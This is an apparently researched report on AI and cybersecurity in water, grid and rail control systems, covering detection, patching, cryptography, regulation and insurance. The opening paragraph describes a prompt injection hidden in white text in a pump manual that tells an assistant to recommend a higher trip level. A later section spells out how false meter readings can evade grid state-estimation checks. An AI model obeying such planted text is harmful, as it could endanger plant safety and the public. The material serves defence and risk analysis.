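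Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. The model receives the operator's question and any documents it consults as a single stream of text, and can't reliably tell information from instructions. An attacker could hide an instruction in a pump manual, in white text on a white page, to recommend a higher trip level for the cut-out. Filters may catch some of these instructions, but it is safer to assume that one will eventually get through. The assistant should therefore have no permission to change the trip level, and the engineer who has that permission should check any change against the original safety analysis. CISA writes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

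Employees can also leak information without any attack on the plant. Thapa and colleagues describe "shadow AI", where staff use unapproved AI tools for work such as troubleshooting. A technician who pastes a network diagram into a public chatbot, for example, puts it on a server outside the plant's control. For some attacks on power grids, this kind of information is the hardest thing for an attacker to get.

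### False readings that agree with each other

Grid operators don't rely on single meters. Software combines many readings into one estimate of the grid's state and looks for readings that don't fit. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed how an attacker can defeat this check. They used a common simplified model of the grid:

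z = Hx + e

Here *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* the true state, *e* the measurement errors, and *H* a table of how each reading depends on the state. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂. If the residual is larger than a set threshold, at least one reading is probably wrong.

Suppose two identical power lines share a load equally. One meter measures each line and a third measures the total, so H = (1, 1, 2). If each line carries 10 megawatts, the meters read 10, 10 and 20. If an attacker changes only the first reading, to 12, the software receives 12, 10 and 20. If all three meters are equally accurate, the best estimate is 10.33 megawatts per line. The first reading is 1.67 megawatts higher than this estimate implies, and the other two are slightly lower. With accurate meters, this mismatch would raise an alarm.

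Now suppose the attacker changes the readings to 12, 12 and 24. They fit a load of 12 megawatts per line perfectly, so the residual is zero and nothing looks wrong.

The same trick works on a grid of any size. If the attacker wants to shift the estimate by *c*, the false amounts to add to the readings are a = Hc. The new residual is

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly the old residual. A stricter threshold can't help, because it would reject the genuine readings just as often.

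In simulations of a grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker usually needed to control only 10 meters to shift one chosen part of the estimate by a specific amount. But the attacker also had to know *H*, which depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Operators don't normally publish this information. The simplified model ignores some of the behaviour of alternating current, so false readings that fit this model perfectly may leave small discrepancies in a fuller one.

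### Which independent measurements expose the attack

In the example with two lines, the attacker has to change all three readings. If the third meter has its own protected connection and still reads 20, the readings become 12, 12 and 20, and the software detects the conflict. A fourth meter on the same compromised network would not help, because the attacker could change its reading too.

On a larger grid, the protected meters must be enough to determine the whole state by themselves. Any shift in the estimate would then conflict with at least one reading that the attacker can't alter. The 300-bus grid needs at least 299 well-chosen protected meters, more than a quarter of its total, because the simplified model has one unknown for every bus except a reference bus. Protecting fewer meters still helps if it forces an attacker to control 50 meters instead of 10.

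Other physical quantities can expose false readings. Suppose an intruder runs the dosing pump at four times its normal rate while the screens show a normal chlorine level. The chemical tank will empty four times as fast, and staff can see this on a simple gauge on its side. A hand-held chlorine test would also expose the false reading. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI's output with alternative sensors, including human senses.

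A braking supervisor could compare wheel-speed readings with radar readings, since false wheel data would not change the radar signal. This works only if the radar signal doesn't pass through the same compromised computer as the wheel readings.

### Detecting an attack in time

Software can make such comparisons continuously. In BATADAL, a 2017 competition with a simulated water network, the winning entry compared readings with a hydraulic model and detected all seven attacks in the test data. That is encouraging, but seven simulated attacks provide little evidence of how often a detector would raise false alarms over years at a real plant.

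False alarms matter because attacks are rare. A detector that checks the dosing plant every five minutes makes about 105,000 checks a year. If one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm, staff get about two false alarms a week. At the earlier estimate of one attack in 1,500 years for an average water system, the detector would produce roughly 158,000 false alarms for each real attack. Staff would stop responding to alarms long before a real attack occurred.

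Thapa and colleagues, who work at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, found this kind of mismatch throughout research on AI security. Their August 2026 review covers 226 sources. Researchers often assume that they can inspect the model, repeat experiments offline and define the attacker in advance. Operators have to keep the plant running, often with a supplier's model they can't inspect, old equipment and few opportunities for testing. The review proposes five criteria for judging whether a security technique would still be useful under those conditions:

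| Criterion | What researchers usually test | What the dosing plant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment latency | A detector's accuracy and speed on recorded data | The pump stops before unsafe water reaches customers |
| Explainability and interpretability | Which inputs influenced an output | The operator can tell whether to accept the dose, override it or switch the model off |
| Adversarial robustness | One kind of manipulation at a time | Safe water even if an attacker combines false readings with a corrupted model |
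| Supply-chain risk mitigation | Signatures and lists of components | Staff know which version is running and can quickly restore the old one |
| Incident response | Logging, fallback and quarantine as separate measures | A rehearsed plan to remove the model, preserve the evidence and keep dosing |

Detection-to-containment latency is probably the most useful of these because it covers people as well as software. Suppose the detector takes 5 minutes, an operator needs 25 to confirm the alarm, and an engineer needs 75 to arrive and stop the pump. The total is 105 minutes, and the water takes four hours to reach the first customers. But if the alarm goes off at night and nobody reads it for six hours, the water will reach them first, however fast the detector is. A relay acts too quickly for people to intervene, so its protection against false readings has to be automatic.

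The criteria have no pass marks, and Thapa and colleagues don't present them as a compliance standard, so an operator still has to decide that 105 minutes is acceptable and 300 is not. The review draws on 157 sources about new AI capabilities for attack and defence but only 23 about failures that spread from one system to another, so its warnings about these failures are more tentative.

### Patching and re-approval

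When somebody finds a flaw in a PLC's software, security staff usually want to install the patch immediately, but safety engineers want to test it first because the patched software is no longer the version that was approved. A patch could slow the scan, reset a limit or alter how the PLC reads a sensor.

A series of technology failures in November 2026 showed that this caution is reasonable. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported problems at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) that appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. A communications failure grounded aircraft for hours. The US government said there was no sign that the outages were linked or caused by attackers. AI played at most an indirect part. It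 is finding more flaws, and organisations that hurry to fix them can introduce new faults. Former security officials gave a similar warning in DiMolfetta's *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (2026).

The same choice arises at the dosing plant, although these were not failures of industrial controllers. Suppose a flaw gives attackers a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into the PLC each month. An untested patch has a 1 in 200 chance of stopping the pump, and a month of testing reduces this to 1 in 2,000. Waiting for the test adds 0.001 to the chance of a break-in and cuts the chance of a stopped pump by 0.0045. Patching at once makes sense only if a break-in would do more than 4.5 times as much harm as a stopped pump.

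If the PLC is on the open internet and attackers are already using the flaw, the monthly chance of an attack might be 1 in 20, which makes waiting much harder to justify. All these probabilities are guesses, but the comparison shows why a rule such as "patch within 30 days" is too slow for some devices and too hasty for others.

Operators can often avoid the choice by blocking access to the flaw. If the flaw is in the PLC's web page, a firewall can block that page while engineers test the patch. Where two controllers share the work, staff can patch the standby first and keep the old version ready on the other. Good separation also reduces how much software needs re-approval, since a patch to the office network should not affect the cut-out.

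Learned components need the same care even when nobody retrains them. An update to the software that runs a neural network can change its speed or the rounding of its calculations, so engineers should repeat the timing tests and compare the old and new outputs on the same data. Thapa and colleagues found that responsibility for approving updates to the AI itself is often unclear, so the contract should name who approves them.

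### Devices that outlive their cryptography

Some security weaknesses have no simple patch. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had discovered flaws in some widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics rather than in any one program, so they have been there from the start. The companies said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and did not name the algorithms. They also said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, and that both companies would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

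Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency also called for crypto-agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another. US federal agencies have a deadline of 2031 (Coker, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, 2026).

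Infrastructure operators will find this much harder than an AI company will. A relay installed in 2026 with a 20-year working life will still be in use in 2046, 15 years after the federal deadline. An assessment prepared for CISA (2023) called industrial control systems "an area of concentrated vulnerability" because their hardware lasts a long time and is spread over wide areas. *CISA's Post-Quantum OT Guidance* (2024) reports CISA's later warning that OT could be the last kind of system to reach the new standards.

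Forged software is usually a greater danger to a relay or a PLC than someone reading old secrets, which may be a bank's main worry. Many devices check a digital signature before they install an update, so an attacker who can forge that signature can make them accept malicious software as genuine. In some devices the checking method is fixed in the hardware, so no update can replace it.

Devices that can switch to post-quantum cryptography may still lack space for its larger keys and signatures. O’Shei (2026), in *Post-quantum migration breaks on network plumbing*, points out that these can overflow network buffers and use up the memory of small devices. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of NIST's main post-quantum signature, ML-DSA, takes 2,420. A standard Ethernet frame carries up to 1,500 bytes, so a substation trip message with an ML-DSA signature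 would not fit in one frame, even if the relay could check the signature within the 3 ms limit. Substations can instead use shared-key tags, which are small and don't rely on the mathematics that quantum computers could break, but the systems that distribute the keys often do.

Many operators don't use secure communication. GovWin's *Contractor Implications of CISA’s OT Cybersecurity Guidance* summarises a CISA report that found cost, complexity, compatibility and bandwidth were among the main obstacles. Johnson (2026) argued in *Tomorrow’s quantum threat is today’s open door* that OT operators should therefore put network separation, equipment inventories and basic controls before post-quantum work.

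Johnson wrote this shortly before the December announcements, but it still seems right for equipment already in service. A small utility whose PLC still has its factory password and can be reached from the internet gains almost nothing from better signatures. New purchases are different, because a company that buys a relay with no spare memory and a fixed algorithm may have to keep it for 20 years.

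A utility can install a gateway that handles the newer cryptography for the old relays. The short cable between the gateway and the relay remains unprotected, so both should be in the same locked cabinet.

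## What laws, regulators and agencies require

The law does not require most of the testing and security work that a careful operator does before letting a machine-learning component run a process. In the United States and the European Union, an outside authority has to approve the system that supervises a train's braking, but the software that sets a town's chlorine dose often needs no approval.

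### Voluntary advice

The most specific advice on AI in OT comes from the joint principles that CISA and its eight partner agencies published in December 2025. There are four:

- Understand AI, including its risks and how to develop it securely, and train staff so that they keep their manual skills.
- Consider whether AI suits the task, what data it would expose and what the supplier has built into the product.
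- Set up governance, with named responsibilities, audits and thorough testing.
- Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely, and add AI failures to the emergency plans.

CISA wants operators to test AI first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems that don't run the plant, and only then in production. Its principles also include the limit on active control without a person in the loop and the warning that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions. CISA says operators should set thresholds for returning to conventional automation, but leaves the numbers to them. For example, a water company might return to its older dosing formula whenever the model's dose differs from the formula's by more than 0.5 milligrams per litre for half an hour.

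The advice begins with whether the plant needs AI at all, which NSA (2025) summarises as adding AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. In CISA's worked example, a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead has to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, but its false alarms need only be "rare". A safety document should set a figure for false alarms rather than for savings, which an operator can judge without CISA's help.

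CISA describes all of this as voluntary. It also acknowledges that current AI standards mostly suit office IT, that auditors may struggle to trace an AI's decisions, and that AI may not meet the safety standards infrastructure requires. An operator could therefore follow every principle and still have no recognised standard to certify its system against.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which CISA recommends, is voluntary. NIST adapts the framework to particular uses through documents called profiles. It published a profile for generative AI in 2024 and outlined plans for one on critical infrastructure in 2026. Such guidance can still gain some force if a contract, a court or an insurer refers to it.

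### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act is binding, and most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the old definition of a safety component risked covering too much. Under the new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

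The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, two months before the amendment became law. They are not binding, even once final. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, the draft sets three conditions for infrastructure:

- The AI must be a safety component, meaning that it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm.
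- It must help manage or operate one of the listed services.
- The operator must be a "critical entity", which a national government designates under a separate EU directive.

The third condition exempts an identical system at a utility that no government has designated. A designated operator doesn't have to tell its supplier about its status, but it can require high-risk compliance in the contract.

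The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, shows how fine the distinctions can be:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | A maintenance forecast for a gas pipeline with independent safety systems |
| Software that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Software that analyses traffic but triggers no changes |
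| A detector of anomalies in grid data that supports decisions on load, stability or shutdown | A detector that warns a grid control centre of a likely outage |

The two detectors in the last row do almost the same job. The Commission exempts the second because it is one precaution among several and the grid can run without it. That may be true when the detector is installed, but staff who have relied on its warnings for five years may no longer look for trouble themselves. The Commission also exempts a forecast of grid imbalances because it sees no direct link to harm, though it accepts that a faulty forecast could affect the grid's stability.

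A learned protection relay should easily qualify as high-risk, since its purpose is to protect the line. So should a neural network that decides when to cut off the dosing pump. A learned controller that sets the chlorine dose, the use closest to what K-water already does, is harder to classify. A wrong dose can make people ill, which suggests the controller is high-risk. But the explanatory text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes safety components as systems that the infrastructure does not need to function, and a plant can't treat water without setting a dose. A supplier could also argue that the independent cut-out removes the danger. Treating the controller as high-risk seems the better reading of the amended definition, but neither the Commission's examples nor a court has settled the question.

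The same explanatory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so a program that watches a grid's communications and alerts staff to intruders is not high-risk. The exclusion makes sense for a program that can only raise an alarm, but less sense for one that can block messages, because it could mistakenly stop a genuine trip command from reaching a circuit breaker. A cautious supplier would assess such a program as a safety component even if it is labelled a cybersecurity tool.

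### Duties and dates under the AI Act

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The supplier also needs a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. The operator must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A company that trains a model for its own plants can have both sets of duties.

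If a high-risk system seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the supplier must report it within two days. The limit for most other serious incidents is 15 days.

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no failure rate, whereas the dosing pump's cut-out has a target of one failure in 500 demands. For infrastructure uses, the supplier checks its own compliance, with no outside assessor.

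Technical standards are meant to make these general duties concrete, and a supplier that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management.

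This delay is one reason why the high-risk duties will start later than planned. The following dates now apply:

| Law | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Operators | October 2024, through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Manufacturers | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, infrastructure uses | Suppliers and operators | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | Mainly manufacturers | 11 December 2027 |
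| AI Act, safety components of regulated products | Suppliers and operators | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's high-risk duties won't apply to a system already in use on 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private water company could install a learned controller in November 2027 and run it for many years outside these rules. The exemption gives companies a reason to buy early and then avoid improvements.

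For systems that keep learning in service, the Act lets a supplier describe planned changes in its first assessment, and those changes then don't require a new one. But a plant that relies on this legal exemption still needs new evidence that the retrained version is safe.

### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on network security, covers operators in energy, transport, drinking water, wastewater and other sectors, whether or not they use AI. Operators must analyse their risks, control access, prepare backups, plan for emergencies and check the security of their suppliers. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be liable for breaches. After a significant incident, the operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

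A learned controller falls under these duties as part of the operator's systems, but NIS2 doesn't require anyone to show that the controller's decisions are safe. The directive also excludes most organisations with fewer than about 50 employees, unless a government has designated them as critical. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline for putting the directive into national law, the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not fully done so.

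The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of digital products, including most PLCs and relays. From December 2027 they must sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates for a support period that reflects the product's expected life. That period must be at least five years unless the expected life is shorter. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products.

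Secure default settings would help against the kind of attack that hit American water systems in July 2026. But the design rules apply only to products sold or substantially modified after the start date, so they won't improve the many PLCs already in service.

Under the amended AI Act (Future of Life Institute text), a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The supplier must still show separately that the system is accurate and robust, because a secure model can still recommend the wrong dose.

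### Grid rules in the United States

The American grid has had binding reliability standards since 2007. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes them, and a federal regulator approves them and can impose fines of more than $1 million a day. The standards generally cover equipment at 100 kilovolts and above. State regulators oversee the local lines that deliver power to most homes, so the same type of relay can come under federal standards on one line and not on another.

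NERC's CIP security standards sort control systems by how much damage their loss could do to the grid. Utilities must restrict access, control the connections into important systems, assess security patches every 35 days and manage risks from suppliers. At the most important control centres, they must also test changes before making them. This test is meant to show that security controls still work and does not have to cover whether new software makes good decisions, so a retrained model could pass and still recommend a dangerous switching action.

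Other standards cover the relays. A utility has to inspect a digital relay every 6 years, or every 12 if the relay monitors itself. After a breaker operates, the utility normally has 120 days to determine whether its protection system acted wrongly. Under these rules, a utility would discover a learned relay's mistakes only after they happened. The 12-year interval also depends on the design staying the same, and yearly retraining would change it.

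NERC treats AI mostly like other software. It has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but the paper is not binding. NERC requires the people who run the transmission grid in real time to hold a certificate, but there is no equivalent examination for an AI that advises them.

### Water rules in the United States

No comparable body sets security standards for water. In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water industry associations joined them. They argued that the EPA had imposed new duties without following the required procedure. A court suspended the policy in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) cites the episode as one of several attempts to strengthen rules that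 ran into legal, political or funding trouble.

A 2018 law still requires community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their electronic controls, and to prepare an emergency plan. They certify to the EPA every five years that they have done so, but they don't need its approval for the controls they choose. Braham, the Minnesota town whose pump stopped in July 2026, has about 1,700 residents and so falls below the threshold, as do most American water systems.

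This law is modest, but the EPA reported in May 2024 that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 did not fully comply with it.

After the 2026 attacks, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported growing support for minimum cybersecurity standards, more money for utilities and better sharing of intelligence. An older proposal would create a body like NERC for water to write standards for the EPA to approve. The American Water Works Association, one of the groups that fought the 2023 policy, supports it. The version introduced in Congress in 2025 covered systems serving at least 3,300 people, so it would also have left out Braham.

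Drinking-water law regulates the water much more closely than the software. American rules limit chlorine to 4 milligrams per litre as an annual average. A plant that held the level at 2 every day except one, when it reached 40, would average about 2.1, so meeting the limit is almost no evidence of how a learned controller behaves on its worst day. Other rules require frequent checks for too little disinfectant, and regulators can act in an emergency.

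### Aircraft and trains

Aviation regulators have gone further in deciding what evidence a learned component needs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels: AI that assists a person, AI that works with a person in a team, and AI that acts largely on its own. EASA's proposed guidance of November 2025 covers the first two levels. Developers would have to define the conditions in which the AI may operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and verify the trained model.

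*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules on AI safety components. The Act mostly leaves aircraft and trains to their own laws. This seems sensible, because authorities in those sectors already examine a design before it enters service.

Rail has little law specific to AI, but its general approval rules are strict. In the European Union, the railway agency or a national authority must authorise a new train. An independent assessor must also review the risk analysis for significant changes that affect safety. If a technical failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, a rate of one failure per billion operating hours is low enough under EU rules. The fleet of 1,000 trains in the earlier example would have to run for about 600 years without such a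 failure to support that figure for a neural network through operation alone.

The European train control specification prescribes how onboard equipment calculates braking curves. A neural network that learned its own curves would probably not comply, even if those curves were better.

### Who approves a relay, a dosing pump and a train's brakes

| Learned component | United States | European Union | Main evidence |
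|---|---|---|---|
| Relay on a transmission line | No approval in advance; auditors check compliance later | Supplier assesses itself from December 2027, if the operator is a critical entity | Maintenance records and reviews of wrong trips; AI Act documentation |
| Controller that sets the chlorine dose | Usually none for the software; a state may have to approve major changes to the plant | Supplier assesses itself if the controller counts as high-risk | Water samples; AI Act documentation where it applies |
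| Supervision of a train's braking | Federal Railroad Administration, where automatic train protection is mandatory | EU railway agency or national authority | Safety case, tests and independent review |

The differences between rail and water regulation follow history more closely than the size of the danger. Railways developed approval systems after more than a century of collisions, while water regulators learned to test the water leaving the plant. A dosing error can reach everyone in a town, but a braking error endangers the people on or near a train.

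A small American utility, or a European one without critical status, may be able to start using a learned dosing controller without outside approval. The utility's own hazard analysis is then the only real check before the controller goes into operation. Advisory tools can also be used without approval almost everywhere.

### The case for binding minimum rules

The main argument for binding rules is that a utility doesn't bear the full cost of its failures. If a pump stops and officials tell residents to boil their water, restaurants and hospitals bear much of the expense. A utility that compares only its own costs and benefits will therefore spend too little on protection.

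Voluntary advice also has a poor record on basic precautions. US agencies told water utilities to replace default passwords after the 2023 attacks, yet attackers still found default passwords in use in 2026. John Gallagher of the security firm Viakoo told Sabin that guidance and advisories alone won't keep pace with attackers. His company sells automated security products, but the July attacks support his claim.

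The strongest objection is cost. If a rule required a part-time security specialist at $50,000 a year, each household would pay about $71 a year in a town of 1,700 people (about 700 households) and about 13 cents a year in a city with 400,000 households. At the earlier estimate of one attack in 1,500 years for an average water system, the specialist would be worth the money only if each prevented attack would have cost at least $75 million.

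That is a good argument against applying a large utility's rules to a small one, but it doesn't rule out a short list of cheap requirements. Suppose it costs $1,000 to take an exposed PLC off the internet, and the PLC has a 1 in 20 chance of being attacked each year if left exposed. The work pays for itself within a year if an attack would cost more than $20,000. The $1,000 cost and the 1 in 20 chance are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for the work not to be worth doing.

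Opponents also worry that rules will encourage paperwork instead of safety and soon be out of date. The EU's missing AI standards show that this concern is real. State inspectors whose expertise is in bacteria may know very little about firewalls. Rules would stay current longer if they specified results instead of products. For example, a regulator could require that no controller be reachable from the open internet and that staff show once a year that they can run the plant by hand.

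For learned components, a similar minimum might be an independent cut-out, a fixed version of the model, and a record of every time a person or a safety system had to intervene. A small utility could ask its supplier to provide most of this. A utility that ignores the 2018 law may ignore a new one too, so enforcement would still need money. The smallest towns would probably also need grants or a shared regional engineer to comply.

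## Which losses insurance policies cover

A utility that installs a learned controller without outside approval still has to pay if something goes wrong, and most utilities expect insurance to cover much of the cost. But insurers designed most policies for either physical damage or computer problems, and an attack on a control system can cause both. The owner of a pump wrecked in such an attack may find that neither policy pays, because the property policy excludes damage caused by cyberattacks and the cyber policy excludes physical damage.

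### What each policy is for

| Policy | What it mainly pays for | Example at the dosing plant |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Physical damage to the operator's own buildings and equipment | A fire destroys a pump |
| Business interruption | Lost income and extra costs during repairs | The plant hires water tankers |
| Cyber | Investigating an attack, restoring data and software, income lost while computers are down | Ransomware locks the billing system |
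| General liability | Injury to other people and damage to their property | A customer falls ill |
| Standalone AI | Losses from specified AI errors | A model performs worse than its supplier promised |

Business interruption cover usually comes with the property policy and pays only if insured physical damage caused the stoppage. If the property policy excludes the damage, the operator normally has no cover for the lost income either.

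Cyber policies often have their own interruption cover, which doesn't require physical damage but typically starts only after a waiting period of several hours. Braham, Minnesota, got its pump running again within a couple of hours in July 2026, so it might have had no interruption claim under such a policy.

### Cyber exclusions in property policies

For years, many property policies neither named nor excluded cyberattacks, so payment depended on how somebody read the policy after the loss. This is known as silent cover. *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020), a guide from the insurance broker BMS, explains how it ended in the London market. In 2019 a British regulator pressed insurers to manage the problem, and from January 2020 Lloyd's of London required its underwriters to say clearly whether they covered cyber losses. Underwriters could either exclude these losses or offer affirmative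 cover, which names the cause of loss and agrees to pay for it.

Many insurers chose to exclude cyber losses. The best-known wording is the Lloyd's Market Association's *Property Cyber and Data Endorsement* (2019), usually called LMA5400. It excludes losses from a "Cyber Act", which is malicious or unauthorised, and from a "Cyber Incident", which includes "any error or omission" in operating a computer system. It still covers "any ensuing fire or explosion which directly results from a Cyber Incident" if no malicious act was involved. The stricter *Property Cyber and Data Exclusion*, LMA5401, has no exception for fire or explosion.

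If a protection relay trips too late and the fault current destroys a transformer, LMA5400 excludes the damage if an attacker delayed the relay. If an accidental software error caused the delay, the policy can pay for a transformer that catches fire but not for one whose windings melt without a fire.

The exclusion could therefore apply to a learned controller even if nobody attacks it. The definition of a computer system includes microcontrollers, so it should also include a PLC. If a neural network runs a pump dry, the insurer can call that an error in operating a computer system. The operator might reply that the software worked as built and nobody made an error. The insurer seems to have the better argument, because the exclusion's wording also includes any partial failure of a computer system.

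Insurers don't have to use these clauses. The Lloyd's Market Association calls them "purely illustrative", according to Intelligent Insurer's *LMA publishes cyber property and marine clauses to aid market clarity*. But the association's *Published LMA Model Cyber Clauses* (2026) lists both for power generation and for commercial property. Another broker, Lockton, adds in *Cyber Property Damage* that most property policies now contain cyber exclusions, and that insurers who write their own usually exclude at least as much as LMA5400 does. Brokers earn money by arranging cover for what these policies exclude, but the published wording supports their warning.

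Cyber policies often leave the same gap, because they usually cover data and software. Some also exclude failures of infrastructure, so that one regional blackout doesn't lead to thousands of claims. But a utility may own the infrastructure that fails. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) notes that one broker's version of the exclusion does not apply to infrastructure the policyholder controls. A utility needs to check that its policy has the same exception.

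### Cover that restores physical damage

BMS describes several ways to buy the missing cover back:

- With affirmative cover, a cyber policy explicitly agrees to pay for physical damage. This costs the most but doesn't depend on another insurer's decision.
- A write-back policy pays for losses that a cyber exclusion removed from the property policy, once the property insurer has rejected the claim. It usually leaves out accidents and lost data.
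- "Difference in conditions" cover is part of a cyber policy and takes over if the property insurer refuses to pay because of a cyber exclusion.

A write-back that restores cover only for attacks is a poor fit for a learned controller, because the controller could wreck a pump without any intruder, and the utility would then have no cover. The utility might also have to prove whether an attack caused the damage, which would be hard if the controller kept no detailed logs.

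Waiting for a rejection can also be a problem, because a town that needs a new pump this week can't wait months for two insurers to agree which of them covers the loss.

### NotPetya and the Merck case

Property policies have long excluded losses from war. Insurers tried to use that exclusion after NotPetya, a destructive program, spread around the world in June 2017. NotPetya reached the drug company Merck through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in total, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023).

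Merck's property policies counted corrupted data as physical damage, so the company claimed under them. The insurers' consultant concluded that people working for Russia had very likely organised the attack. Most of the insurers then refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents.

Merck won at trial in 2021 and on appeal in 2023, when $699,475,000 was still in dispute. The trial judge reasoned that the insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming more common but had not changed their policy wording, so Merck could expect the war exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare. The appeal judges said that applying the exclusion would stretch the word "hostile" to its limit, because the NotPetya attack hit a noncombatant firm outside any armed conflict (Sams, 2023, *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to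 NotPetya Attack*).

The remaining insurers settled with Merck in January 2024, before New Jersey's highest court could rule, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The terms are confidential.

The Merck case would give a water company limited help today. It concerned old policy wording in one state, and the trial judge's reasoning is much weaker against a clause that names cyberattacks. A utility attacked by a country at war with its own would also find it harder than Merck did to argue that it was a bystander.

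### Exclusions for state-backed attacks

Insurers have since written clauses specifically for cyberattacks by states. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, dated January 2023, is for commercial cyber policies. It excludes:

- losses from war, which it defines as armed conflict involving physical force;
- losses from a state's cyber operation "carried out as part of a war", or in immediate preparation for one;
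- losses from a state's cyber operation that has a "major detrimental impact" on a country's security, or on its functioning because an essential service was disrupted.

An attack on one small water plant would probably not have a major impact on a whole country, but the clause sets no minimum amount of damage for an attack that is part of a war. The United States and Iran were at war in July 2026. If an insurer could prove that Iran attacked American water systems as part of that war, the clause would let it refuse even a $20,000 claim.

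Proving that the war exclusion applies to a cyberattack is difficult. The clause leaves the burden of proof on the insurer, and both sides must consider the "objectively reasonable evidence" available to them, which may include a government's formal attribution of the attack to a state. In its briefing *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023), the law firm Clifford Chance expected attribution to cause more disputes than any other issue. Some other versions of the clause contain no text on attribution.

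The July attacks show how difficult it can be to prove who was behind a cyberattack. The US government did not formally blame Iran, even though its intelligence agencies were reportedly confident that Iran was responsible. An insurer that hasn't seen the classified evidence can't present it in court. The Merck rulings don't establish how much proof is enough, because the courts decided the case without settling who launched NotPetya.

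Suppose an insurer has a 70% chance of convincing a court that Iran was responsible and, if it succeeds, an 80% chance of showing that the attack was part of the war. The exclusion would then apply with a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. An otherwise valid claim for $1 million would be worth about $440,000 before legal costs, and a small town might accept less to avoid a trial.

### AI exclusions and silent insurers

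Some insurers are now moving to exclude losses from AI, as they did with cyberattacks. In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO subsidiary writes standard American policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for injury and property damage caused by generative AI. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) also describes a much broader exclusion that the insurer W. R. Berkley wrote for certain specialist policies. It removes cover for nearly anything connected with AI, including its use, its development and executives' statements about it.

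Generative AI usually means software that produces text, images or similar content. A decision tree that predicts a coagulant dose, like many of K-water's models, would not normally count, so Verisk's exclusion might not apply to it. The exclusion is more likely to apply if a language model recommends a dangerous dose and an operator accepts it.

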